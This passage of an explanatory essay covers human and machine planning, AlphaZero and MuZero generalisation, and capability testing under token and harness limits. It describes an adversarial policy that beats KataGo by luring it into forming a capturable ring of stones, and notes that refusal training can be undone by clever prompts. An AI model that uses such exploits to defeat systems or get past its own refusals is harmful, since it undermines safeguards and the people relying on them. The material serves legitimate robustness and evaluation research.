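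This learner is more flexible than a simple habit and needs less computation than a full search. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, places it at one end of a continuum, with step-by-step simulation at the other. Plans made of larger chunks, such as "drive to the airport", skip the individual turns and fall in between. A test that only separates planning from habit will therefore miss some of the ways people think ahead.

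Conversely, some planning looks like habit. Suppose someone wrongly believes that the routes in the two-step task change from time to time. When choosing X leads to pink and earns a reward, they conclude that X is now the way to pink and choose it again to return there. They are planning with a false model, but a psychologist would count the choice as model-free. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, Feher da Silva and Hare argued in 2020 that such wrong assumptions could explain much of people's apparent habit.

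A clearer explanation of the routes might prevent this mistake. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women* describes a version of the task in which people first choose between magic carpets, and a carpet bound for Blue Mountain sometimes lands on Pink Mountain. This story may help people see that a rare landing is an accident and doesn't help predict where the carpet will go next time.

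The original task also gives people little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won money in 55.7% of rounds, a simple model-free learner in 55.8%, and an agent choosing at random in 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reached the same conclusion with its own simulations. When Akam and colleagues simulated a simplified version with clearer differences between good and bad options, the planner won 64.9% of rounds and the model-free learner 59.4%.

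These objections make the 61% and 39% weights unreliable as a measure of how much people plan in general. The first line of criticism suggests that the task can overstate planning, and the second that it can understate it. Clever habits are a bigger worry with animals, which may practise for thousands of rounds, than with people who have just read an explanation of the routes. Akam and colleagues accept that the evidence for planning is strong in people who receive those instructions.

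### Rehearsing the future in the brain

Brain recordings give more direct evidence of simulation. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus are active when the rat is in a particular spot, so researchers can use them to work out which location the brain is representing. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, the cells represent locations ahead of it, first along one possible path and then along another. These sequences often match the route the rat then takes.

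The method resembles the probes used on chess and Sokoban networks, and it has the same weakness. It shows that the brain represents a future path and that this representation correlates with the choice, but it doesn't prove that the rat chooses by comparing the sweeps. Bush and colleagues edited the planned routes inside their Sokoban agent and saw it change course, but the rat recordings don't include a similar test.

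Researchers have found similar sequences in people by measuring the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that fast sequences move from one simulated state to the next in 40 to 200 milliseconds. In a 2024 preprint, Vikbladh and colleagues also describe a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per state, which may be closer to what people experience as thinking something through. Nobody knows yet whether the fast and slow processes have different functions.

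In ten seconds, a person can simulate only 12 or 13 states at the slower speed, while the fast sequences could cover between 50 and 250. Both are far fewer than the 80,000 positions AlphaZero examined each second, so a person has to choose very carefully what to simulate.

Kokotajlo roughly estimates that the brain performs 100 sequential steps per second, so simulating one state at the slower speed, 0.8 seconds, takes about 80 steps. Leela's network looks several moves ahead with far fewer than 80 layers, so the human figure isn't a minimum for machines.

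People simulate while making a decision, when they receive a reward, and during rests between rounds of a task. One theory is that the model-free system learns from these simulations as well as from real experience. If so, someone who reacts without thinking may be using the results of earlier planning. Some human habits would then be amortized planning, much like the moves AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its searches.

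### How people keep the search small

The number of possible futures grows as quickly for people as for chess programs, but psychologists have found several ways people avoid examining most of them.

One way people limit their planning is by pruning the options they consider. In experiments by Huys and colleagues, people moved through a network of states by repeatedly choosing between two options, and gained or lost money at every move. To do as well as possible, they sometimes had to accept a large loss to reach a larger gain. People looked along several branches but tended to abandon unpromising ones.

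Suppose one path loses 70 points and then gains 140, while another gains 20 points twice. The first path is better by 30 points, but someone who stops considering it after the loss will never find that out. This human form of pruning saves more effort than alpha-beta pruning, which skips only moves that can't change the answer, but it misses some of the best plans.

People also limit how far ahead they look. In another experiment, a grid of disks scrolled down a touchscreen, and people had to trace the path with the largest total area of disks. Their choices fitted a model that planned several steps ahead. When their resources ran short, they preferred to look less far ahead or update their plan less often rather than calculate less precisely.

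Someone who stops searching after a few steps still needs to judge the situation at the end of them. The theory called "plan until habit" proposes that people use their learned values for this. The estimated value of a plan that looks d steps ahead is

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_d + V(s_d)

Here r₁ to r_d are the rewards the person imagines along the way, and V(s_d) is the value they assign by habit to the state they end up in. When d is zero, the person acts purely from habit. As d grows, a larger share of the estimate comes from simulation.

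A commuter choosing between two roads might imagine the first few junctions on each and then rely on her general feeling about the rest. If a bridge further along closed yesterday and she hasn't heard, her feeling will be out of date, and thinking harder about the first few junctions won't help. Shannon's chess program had the same weakness, because it searched a few moves ahead and then relied on a rough estimate of the resulting position.

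"Plan until habit" explains why people look less far ahead under time pressure, why the size of the rewards influences which branches they explore, and why their behaviour shifts gradually from planning to habit as they practise. It also offers another interpretation of the percentages from the two-step task. Every decision could contain some planning and some habit, so people wouldn't need two rival systems that each recommend an action.

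People can also simplify a problem by breaking it into parts or leaving out details that don't matter for the decision. Someone planning a route through a building, for example, will ignore most of the furniture. Searching the simplified problem takes fewer steps, but the quality of the search depends on recognizing which details can safely be left out.

### What chess experts do better

If people combine search with learned judgement, experts could be better at either. Researchers have favoured chess players for studying this question since the 1940s, when Adriaan de Groot ran thinking-aloud experiments. He recorded weaker players as well as the chess master whom Shannon described, and found no difference in how stronger and weaker players searched.

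De Groot did find that stronger players, after looking at a position, could put more of the pieces back in the right places. In 1973, Chase and Simon repeated the experiment and added a control with scrambled pieces, often in positions that broke the rules of chess. Players reconstructed legal positions better than scrambled ones, so the experts' advantage couldn't come simply from a better memory for objects on a board. Chase and Simon proposed that experts store familiar groups of pieces as single units, or chunks.

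Many psychologists concluded from this that chess skill is mainly pattern recognition. On this view, an expert sees what matters in a position and so considers better moves, without necessarily searching further. Some later studies also found no difference in search between experts and novices, and eye-tracking experiments found that experts have perceptual advantages specific to chess.

Other researchers tried to disrupt search without affecting recognition by making people play quickly or count backwards while choosing a move. This hurt experts more than novices, although it should have had little effect on experts if they relied only on recognition. Studies that measured search directly also found differences. Fernand Gobet, a leading advocate of the recognition theory, co-wrote a 2004 paper which concluded that skilled players search more and deeper.

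One compromise view is that novices become experts mainly by searching deeper, and experts become grandmasters mainly through better recognition. The evidence has never settled how much search and recognition each contribute to chess skill, partly because chess is so complicated that psychologists still have no model of the steps a person takes to choose a move. Without one, they can't easily measure how far ahead a player looked, and players' accounts of their own thinking may be incomplete.

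### Measuring depth in four-in-a-row

The two-step task has the opposite drawback. Its tree is small enough for people to explore completely, so it can't show how they cope with a large one, as *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* points out. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a game in between. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are quick to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue.

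One computer model of a human player rates a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, and adding up their weights. It then expands the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, rates the new positions, and repeats the process, dropping branches that look poor. To allow for human mistakes, the model adds random error to its ratings and leaves out some patterns on each move.

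The researchers fitted the model separately to each of 40 people who played against one another. It predicted 40.8% of the moves left out of the fitting, in a game where a player may have dozens of empty squares to choose from. The researchers also compared it with 22 alternatives and couldn't predict people's choices well without the search, the ratings or the oversights.

People's choices alone can't prove that they search, so the team looked for other evidence. How much the model searched in a position helped predict how long people thought about it, with an average correlation of 0.35. The team also tracked the eye movements of ten people and found a correlation of 0.54 between the squares they looked at and the squares the model considered. Thirty observers who knew the game tried to distinguish the model's play from a human's and were right only 55.4% of the time. These results make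 the model a believable account of how people play, though a different process could produce similar results.

Another 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Van Opheusden and colleagues used the model to estimate how many moves ahead people planned in each session, how often they overlooked a pattern, and how well their ratings of positions matched the true values. Players gained about 90 Elo points, enough for an expected score of about 63% against their former selves.

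| What changed between the first and fifth sessions | Contribution to playing strength |
|---|---|
| Deeper planning | +36 Elo |
| Fewer overlooked patterns | +46 Elo |
| Quality of ratings | −7 Elo |

These contributions add up to about 75 points, so the model doesn't explain the whole improvement, and the margins of error are wide. Still, people planned further ahead and paid better attention, while their basic judgement of positions didn't improve. They also played faster in later sessions, so they weren't looking further ahead simply by taking more time.

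The result held outside the laboratory, among 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games on a phone app. These players also planned more deeply and overlooked less with experience, but they got better at rating positions too. They had started out worse at this than the laboratory players, so they had more to learn. People can therefore reach the same skill through different improvements, depending on where they start. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess and Go, where many important features take years to learn.

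Estimates of how many moves ahead people plan should be treated more cautiously than estimates of how that depth changes. The model estimated that people plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than players reported or earlier studies found. This is partly because the model often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing, while people know better when to stop. With a more realistic stopping rule, van Opheusden and colleagues got lower estimates, but depth still increased with skill. They also think people plan the first few moves concretely and the later ones only loosely.

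*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study in the old debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognition or search. The study also suggests a way to connect the two. In a memory test with 38 people, the stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to rate positions. If a player recognises a pattern more quickly, each rating takes less time, which leaves time for more ratings. Better recognition would then produce deeper search, and an experiment that tested the two as competing explanations could find evidence for either.

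### AlphaZero at the same game

Because four-in-a-row is simple, researchers can also compare people with programs that learned the game through self-play. In *Limitations in planning abilities in AlphaZero*, Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) trained AlphaZero on the game. They found that it played strongly but failed 45% of a set of puzzles, and that it lacked some of the features people use to judge a position.

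The size of this weakness is uncertain. A second conference version, *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, gives a failure rate of 93% and reports that adding a value function modelled on human play improved accuracy on the puzzles by 15%. Both versions report that AlphaZero succeeded in whole games but failed surprisingly in particular positions, as Leela's network did with the mates it missed.

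The laboratory players began with roughly the right idea of which patterns matter, and improved mostly by searching more deeply and overlooking less. AlphaZero starts with random weights, so it has to learn what makes a position good before its search is much use. The improvement on the puzzles suggests that at least some of the missing human features would have been useful, although a program that lacks a human feature may have found a better one.

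### Less time to think

Time limits show most clearly that one person's competence depends on both search and first judgement. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, chosen at random for each game. The model's estimate of their planning depth was about 0.6 of a move higher at 20 seconds than at 5. These people had the same knowledge under every limit, but they relied less on search and more on their first judgement when they were rushed.

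Deeper planning didn't make them play better. At the longest time limit they overlooked patterns more often, and the researchers think this cancelled out the benefit. Experts play much worse when they have to hurry, so more thinking time clearly can improve a chess player's decisions, and people do plan in the strict sense. But the result shows that a longer search helps only if the player stays attentive enough to judge what it finds.

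People also decide how to spend their thinking time. Russek and colleagues studied about 12.5 million online chess games and used Stockfish to estimate how much a deeper search would improve the choice of move in each position. Players, especially strong ones, thought for longer where searching would help more. To do this, they had to recognise that a position needed thought before searching it, which is part of the skill of planning.

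Even with little time to search, a grandmaster playing blitz beats almost everyone. This play is competent even though it relies on recognition, but it isn't the best the grandmaster can do. With two hours on the clock, the same person can search for a move that recognition alone would have missed.

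## How search and learned policies cope with new situations

Two agents can get the same score on a test and behave very differently when conditions change, as the three adding programs did with larger numbers. The competence view is most open to objection in such cases. In theory, an agent that searches should cope better with change than one that applies a learned policy. A small maze shows why, and when searching doesn't help.

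### A maze with a locked door

Suppose a maze has two routes from the start to the goal. The north route takes 6 steps and has a door after the third step, while the south route takes 10 steps. One agent has a map and searches it for the shortest route. The other has a policy network, trained only in this maze, that takes in the agent's position and outputs a direction. Both agents go north and reach the goal in 6 steps every time.

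Now someone locks the door and marks this on the map. The searcher finds that the north route no longer reaches the goal, and goes south. The network still receives only the agent's position, so it still outputs "north". Pushing against the locked door doesn't change that position, so the agent will keep pushing until someone retrains the network. If someone moves the goal instead, the searcher plans a route to the new place and the network's agent goes to the old one, much as an overtrained animal keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

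A network that also takes the walls and the goal as input, and has trained on thousands of mazes, might turn south straight away. But to do well at that many goals, it would have to learn a lot about the effects of its actions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a version of this. If an agent comes close enough to the best possible results on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals, it must have learned an accurate model of its environment, which an observer can work out from its choices. The proof assumes the agent can see the whole state of its environment, and it doesn't show that the agent simulates anything. An agent that is good at only one goal may have no such model.

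Searchers can fail too. If nobody updates the map, the searcher plans a route through the locked door. It can also fail with a correct map, because most searches stop before the end and use a value network to rate the place they have reached. Say that reaching the goal is worth 1, less 5% for each step, so that a square n steps away has a value of 0.95ⁿ. The square in front of the door was three steps from the goal, so the network learned to rate it at 0.95³, or about 0.86, and it still does after someone locks the door. A search that looks three steps ahead from the start then finds

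North: 0.95³ × 0.95³ = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

South: 0.95³ × 0.95⁷ = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The agent goes north. Its map shows the locked door, but the search ends in front of it, and the network rates that position as if the door were open. In a deeper search, the best plan to the north just wastes the extra steps, each of which lowers its value by another 5%. For a search of d steps, north is worth 0.95^(d+3), while south stays at 0.95¹⁰. The two are equal at seven steps, so the agent turns south only when it searches at least eight steps ahead. With four directions to try at each step, an eight-step search covers 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences.

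### AlphaZero when the walls move

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*. They trained AlphaZero agents on 8 × 8 grids crossed by two walls, each with a hole on the left or the right. They then moved the holes and gave the search the correct new layout without retraining the network.

When both holes switched sides, standard AlphaZero did badly even with a fairly large search. The researchers then removed the search's bonus for exploring, kept part of the search tree from one step to the next, and stopped any simulated path from returning to a square it had already visited. With these changes and the same network, the agent solved the switched mazes even with a small search.

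The ban on revisiting squares mattered most. Without it, the agent scored close to zero however much it searched, and it never got past the wall even with a tree of 512 nodes. Walking into a wall carried no penalty except lost time, so the outdated ratings near the old hole fell very slowly. In the example with the locked door, the same ban would stop the search from wasting steps in the north.

These results show that search with an accurate model can overcome an outdated network, but that simply adding search may not be enough. The mazes were tiny and did not change during each test. Tamassia and Böhmer warn that keeping an old search tree could do harm if the layout kept changing.

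### What planning contributed to MuZero

Outside board games, an agent may have to learn its model as well. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied what planning contributed to MuZero, which searches with a learned model. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, 9 × 9 Go and controlling simulated bodies.

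Search can help such an agent by providing better targets for the network to copy, choosing the actions that produce its training experience, and choosing its actions after training. The researchers switched these uses on and off, scoring the results on a scale where an untrained network is 0% and the full MuZero is 100%.

| Where the agent used a full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training targets came from one step of look-ahead) | 46.7% |
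| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions in training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and choosing actions afterwards | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from using search during training, and the network could keep that benefit after search was turned off. Only Go and one control task gained much from search after training. Searching two steps ahead was enough to train reasonably good networks, even for Sokoban and Go, where the researchers had expected deeper search to matter.

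They had also expected planning to help agents cope with new conditions, so they trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game, then tested them in a different kind of maze. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but scores dropped sharply beyond that. Small errors in a learned model add up over a long simulation.

The researchers then let the agents search with the game's own simulator, which makes no such errors. Search helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But the scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Since the simulator was accurate, Hamrick and colleagues blamed the learned values and policy.

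Another test shows how a faulty value network can make a search choose worse actions. Trained agents had to try every action equally instead of favouring those the policy network recommended. Their performance fell sharply, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, they did much worse than they would have by using the policy network without search.

Hamrick and colleagues think this happened because the value network had learned mostly from situations a good policy leads to, so its ratings of other situations were less accurate. Suppose the right action is worth 0.80 and four others are worth 0.30, but the network rates one of the four at 0.90. An agent that follows its policy may never consider that action, while an agent that compares the ratings of all five will choose it. A search that examines more unfamiliar options has more chances to find one that the network badly overrates.

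Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning alone doesn't make an agent generalise well. Search struggles to make up for a policy and values that don't carry over to a new situation, and may not be needed when they do. That was a fair reading of MuZero in 2020, but Tamassia and Böhmer later showed that some failures of AlphaZero-style agents come from how they search, at least in small mazes.

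### Learned models on unseen maps

Some newer experiments favour planning more strongly. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a planner with five methods that learn a policy directly. LeCun, a co-author, argues that agents need world models to plan. The planner learns to turn a picture of a maze into a list of numbers and to predict how each action will change those numbers. To choose an action, it uses these predictions to test sequences of actions and picks a sequence predicted to bring it close to the goal.

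All six methods reached 100% success in a single fixed maze, so that test did not show how differently they would handle new mazes. When the researchers trained them on several mazes and tested them on new ones, only the planner succeeded reliably, and it did so even after training on just five layouts. The learned policies did worse the more a new maze differed from the ones in training.

In a simpler world with two rooms and a door, the planner did worse than the learned policies when trained on plentiful, good data. It reached the goal 79.6% of the time, while they succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. The researchers then removed every recording in which the agent went through the door. The planner's success rate fell to 34.4%, and four of the policies fell to between 8% and 26%, but the fifth, HILP, stayed at 100%. HILP learns a representation in which the distance between two places reflects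 the number of steps between them, then learns to move in any direction through it. With the right representation, a learned policy can therefore combine pieces of experience better than a planner, though HILP failed in the new mazes.

Sobal and colleagues also changed the task from reaching a place to escaping a pursuer. They only had to reverse the planner's objective, so that it looked for actions that took it further from the pursuer. They could reverse HILP's direction in a similar way, but it was worse at escaping. The planner was more flexible but ran about 100 times slower than the policies, and they don't know whether the results would hold for physical robots.

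A learned model can also become less accurate when the goal changes, since a new goal may take the agent into situations that its training data hardly covered. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested this with models that received the exact state of the world instead of images, and they still didn't predict reliably for every new goal. Predictions remained much more accurate when the agent moved through free space than when it had to push objects. Errors also mattered less in free space, because many paths lead to the goal, while only a few sequences of pushes will put an object where it needs to go.

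A planner can avoid some of these errors if someone gives it the rules in words. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a game's written rules into a program that simulates the game, and MCTS uses that program to choose moves. Google DeepMind researchers tested this on ten games, including four they had invented. The agent can play a new game without retraining, but mistakes in the program can make its plans worse.

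*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the experiment with familiar games. In Connect Four, search using a program written by a language model won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing its own moves. But a program that passes every check on a sample of moves can still lead to bad play, because it may contain an error in a position that the sample missed and the search depends on.

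### Chess with unfamiliar pieces and goals

Chess variants let us compare search with a learned policy in a new setting whose rules are exact. DeepMind's smallest chess transformer played much worse in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár explored this weakness further in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). They removed unusual positions, such as those with three white queens, from the training data, then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the move Stockfish rates best.

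The network had learned to make mostly legal moves in unusual positions, but not to play them well. On boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but it chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time.

The researchers also played the network against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess, it finished third of the six players, 115 points above the version at skill level 2. In Chess960, it finished fifth, 124 points below that version. Stockfish searches for a good move in the same way wherever the pieces start, so the change weakens it less.

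On the website Lichess, however, the network's rating was almost the same in Chess960 (1571) as in ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so the shuffled pieces make the game harder for both sides. A test can therefore miss a weakness that the opponents share.

Search also had a problem in a variant called Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because its search has the wrong objective, checkmating a king that isn't there. The researchers had to use another version, whose programmers had built in the new rules. The network played badly and came last against this program, but without any change to its weights it made legal moves about 96% of the time and won 31 of its 250 games as White.

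### Beating superhuman Go programs

A Go program has an exact model of the game, because the rules never change, and it can search far more positions than any person. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains and searches much as AlphaZero does.

An attacking program learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position, and its search used the outputs to predict KataGo's moves. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

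The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is usually above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The attacker plays poorly in general and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

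With more search, KataGo lost to the attacker less often, but it still lost most games. Without search, it lost all 1,000 games. At 4,096 simulations per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human, the attacker still won 97.3% of games. At 10 million simulations per move, which would take KataGo over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

The maze with the locked door suggests why. KataGo's search applies the capture rule exactly, but unless a simulated line reaches the capture, it relies on a network that rates the ring as safe. The policy network may also steer the search away from the moves that would expose the danger. Extra simulations help only if some of them go far enough along the right line.

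KataGo's developers then retrained it, starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker lost all 50 games against a retrained network that ran just 32 search simulations per move. But the attacker learned another form of the same attack when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried stronger defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had received more of this training, and they trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. They also built a Go program with a transformer, in case the fault lay in the convolutional network that KataGo uses.

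| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo retrained, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo retrained, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo retrained, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo retrained, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
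| Defender after nine rounds, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different attackers, so they don't measure a steady decline in vulnerability. The attackers all captured rings of stones, though the rings differed in shape. People can see that the attacks are alike and defend against all of them in much the same way, but the retrained networks didn't generalise so well. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but worked less well against a longer search.

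Retraining did make the programs harder to beat. The separate attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 simulations and made no further progress, and finding new attacks took far more computation than learning to resist a known one. Tseng and colleagues therefore think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. They suspect the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may never have to learn about these rings.

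### What comes from search, training and the model

The same network can do better with a different or longer search, as the mazes and the Go attacks show. Search also lets an agent act on a new map or goal without changing its weights. A learned policy can respond to a new map or goal only if it receives that information and has been trained to use it. The advantages of search come from the mechanism, and so does the extra time each decision takes.

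The weakness in Go comes mainly from training. Every version of KataGo searched with the exact rules, and changing the network from convolutional to transformer didn't remove the weakness. Retraining changed how often the attacks worked. Search reduced losses, but the program had the same weakness with or without it.

MuZero struggled in the new mazes partly because of its model. With the real simulator, it could search much longer before its scores fell. They still fell eventually, so its values and policy also contributed to the problem. In the tests by Sobal and colleagues, the planner did better than the other agents on new maps because its model carried over to them. In familiar surroundings, the best method depended on the amount and quality of the data.

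Predicting what an agent will do in an untested situation requires knowing more than that it searches. It also requires knowing whether the agent's model is accurate there, how far ahead it can look, and how well it can judge the states where its search stops. If the agent has learned to seek a harmful result and does well on all three, it may find a new route to that result when a learned policy would fail, which is the danger Carlsmith had in mind. If its value estimates have a blind spot like KataGo's, it may be far better than any human on average and still lose to an amateur who knows how to exploit that blind spot.

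## What tests of behaviour can and cannot show about capability

Developers and governments judge how dangerous an AI system is mostly by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. This method suits the view that only competence matters, because it measures results and ignores what produced them. But a test samples a few situations under conditions the tester chose, and people then use the score to predict what the system will do under other conditions. How far the score justifies those predictions depends partly on what it means to say that a model is capable of something.

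### When a model counts as able to do something

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use the example of Kevin, an imaginary expert who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One right answer could be luck, so we would show him many vases. If he did badly in poor light, we wouldn't conclude that he lacked the skill. Even a perfect score could mislead us, because Kevin might have seen all the vases before and memorised their labels, or he might be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be more worn.

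Their definition deals with all these cases. A model can do X if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries to. The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software around the network. Here, a model "tries" to do X if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, which requires no will or consciousness.

A tester can find out whether a model is trying to add by changing the question. If the model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and rephrasing the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. A model told to always output 57 would get the original sum right but fail the first check.

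This is close to the competence view, because it doesn't require a model to use any particular method. Harding and Sharadin accept that Kevin could detect forgeries by a shortcut, if the shortcut gave the right answer for every vase. But they don't think behaviour is always enough to judge capability. It may be unclear how much rewording rules out a memorised answer, and some tasks, such as translation, allow few changes to the input that shouldn't affect the output. In such cases, they say, researchers may have to look inside the model to find out what it was doing.

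### Why a failure proves less than a success

Under the definition, a tester can show that a model has an ability by finding one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds. To show that the model lacks the ability, the tester would have to rule out every set of conditions, and nobody can try every prompt, tool and computing budget.

A model may fail a test because it never tried. Companies use human ratings to train their models to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model attempts such tasks, and has little effect on its chance of success when it tries. As evidence, they point out that a little further training or a cleverly worded prompt can bring the behaviour back. A tester who asks for help with a crime and gets a refusal has therefore learned little about whether the model could have helped.

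Prompts affect performance on harmless tasks too. A few worked examples can show which task the tester means, and asking for step-by-step reasoning makes success more likely. An ability can also operate inside a network without determining its output, as when Leela's network computed winning chess moves internally but output different ones.

A success is better evidence, but only of ability under the conditions of the test. KataGo had beaten almost everyone before an amateur beat it with the ring attack. A success can also come from repetition. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. The 64% matters if someone can easily try again and knows when an attempt has worked, as a hacker often does. A patient who needs one correct diagnosis should care about the 5%. Harding and Sharadin similarly let the required reliability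 vary with the ability, since a single success would be worrying for some harmful abilities.

### How a token limit hides an ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs a 32-step hacking exercise called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the exercise with a budget below 30 million tokens.

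If a tester had stopped every run after 10 million tokens, all the models would have failed. Running the test five times would have used 50 million tokens in total, but it wouldn't have helped, because each run would have started again from the first step. If the tester recorded only whether a model finished, the strongest model would have scored zero, the same as a model that couldn't take the first step.

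The tester could have learned more by plotting completed steps against tokens used. If a model is still making progress when its budget runs out, its score is only a lower bound on what it can do.

AISI found the same effect across a larger set of hacking tasks. It summarises the results as an 80% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model has an 80% chance of completing.

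| Model | Horizon with 2.5 million tokens | Horizon with 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

With 20 times the token budget, the horizons were six or seven times as long. The token limit was probably a large part of what stopped the models at the lower budget. The Last Ones takes at least 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work, so by a rough calculation, 2.5 million tokens would cover about 1 hour and 40 minutes of work, close to the measured horizon of 2 hours. At the higher budget, the same rate would allow 33 hours, far more than the measured 14, so other weaknesses were probably limiting the models.

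The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it probably extends the trend beyond any task the models attempted. In another post, AISI said the longest task in this set was 12 hours.

In both hacking and software engineering, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with how long the task takes a skilled person. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for judging danger. It can also make progress look slower. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

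### What a rising or flat curve means

Giving a model more tokens doesn't improve its score on every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. Scores kept rising well past the usual budget in advanced mathematics and command-line tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

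AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. This fits the experience with game programs, where search helps only if there is a way to distinguish good moves from bad ones. A model answering a medical question has no comparable way to detect a wrong answer.

McFadyen and colleagues also tested the effect of outside checking. In one condition, the model was told after each answer whether it was correct, and it could submit up to 999 answers. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. Being able to resubmit improved scores on every benchmark in the main experiment, but feedback on correctness mattered most in software engineering and on a set of expert-level academic questions. A score from the first condition measures a model together with a perfect checker, so it applies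 best to people who have one.

A flat curve is harder to interpret than a rising one. It may mean the model has reached its limit, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on turns, a time-out or poor handling of a long conversation can produce the same shape. A tester who sees a plateau should therefore change the set-up before concluding that more computing time would not help.

Testing at many budgets takes a lot of compute, but a tester can get several points on the curve from a single run. *LLM Complexity* (2026) has a model write up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, cuts the text off at various lengths from 1,000 tokens upwards, and asks for an answer each time. Since all the answers come from the same chain of reasoning, the differences between them aren't due to chance variation between runs. However, a model told in advance that it had only 1,000 tokens might have used them differently.

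### Two scores for the same model

The software around a model can affect its score even more than its budget does. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore each game to discover its rules and goal. Humans can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the organisation's Standard set-up and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. In the Standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both set-ups at six levels of reasoning effort.

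| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

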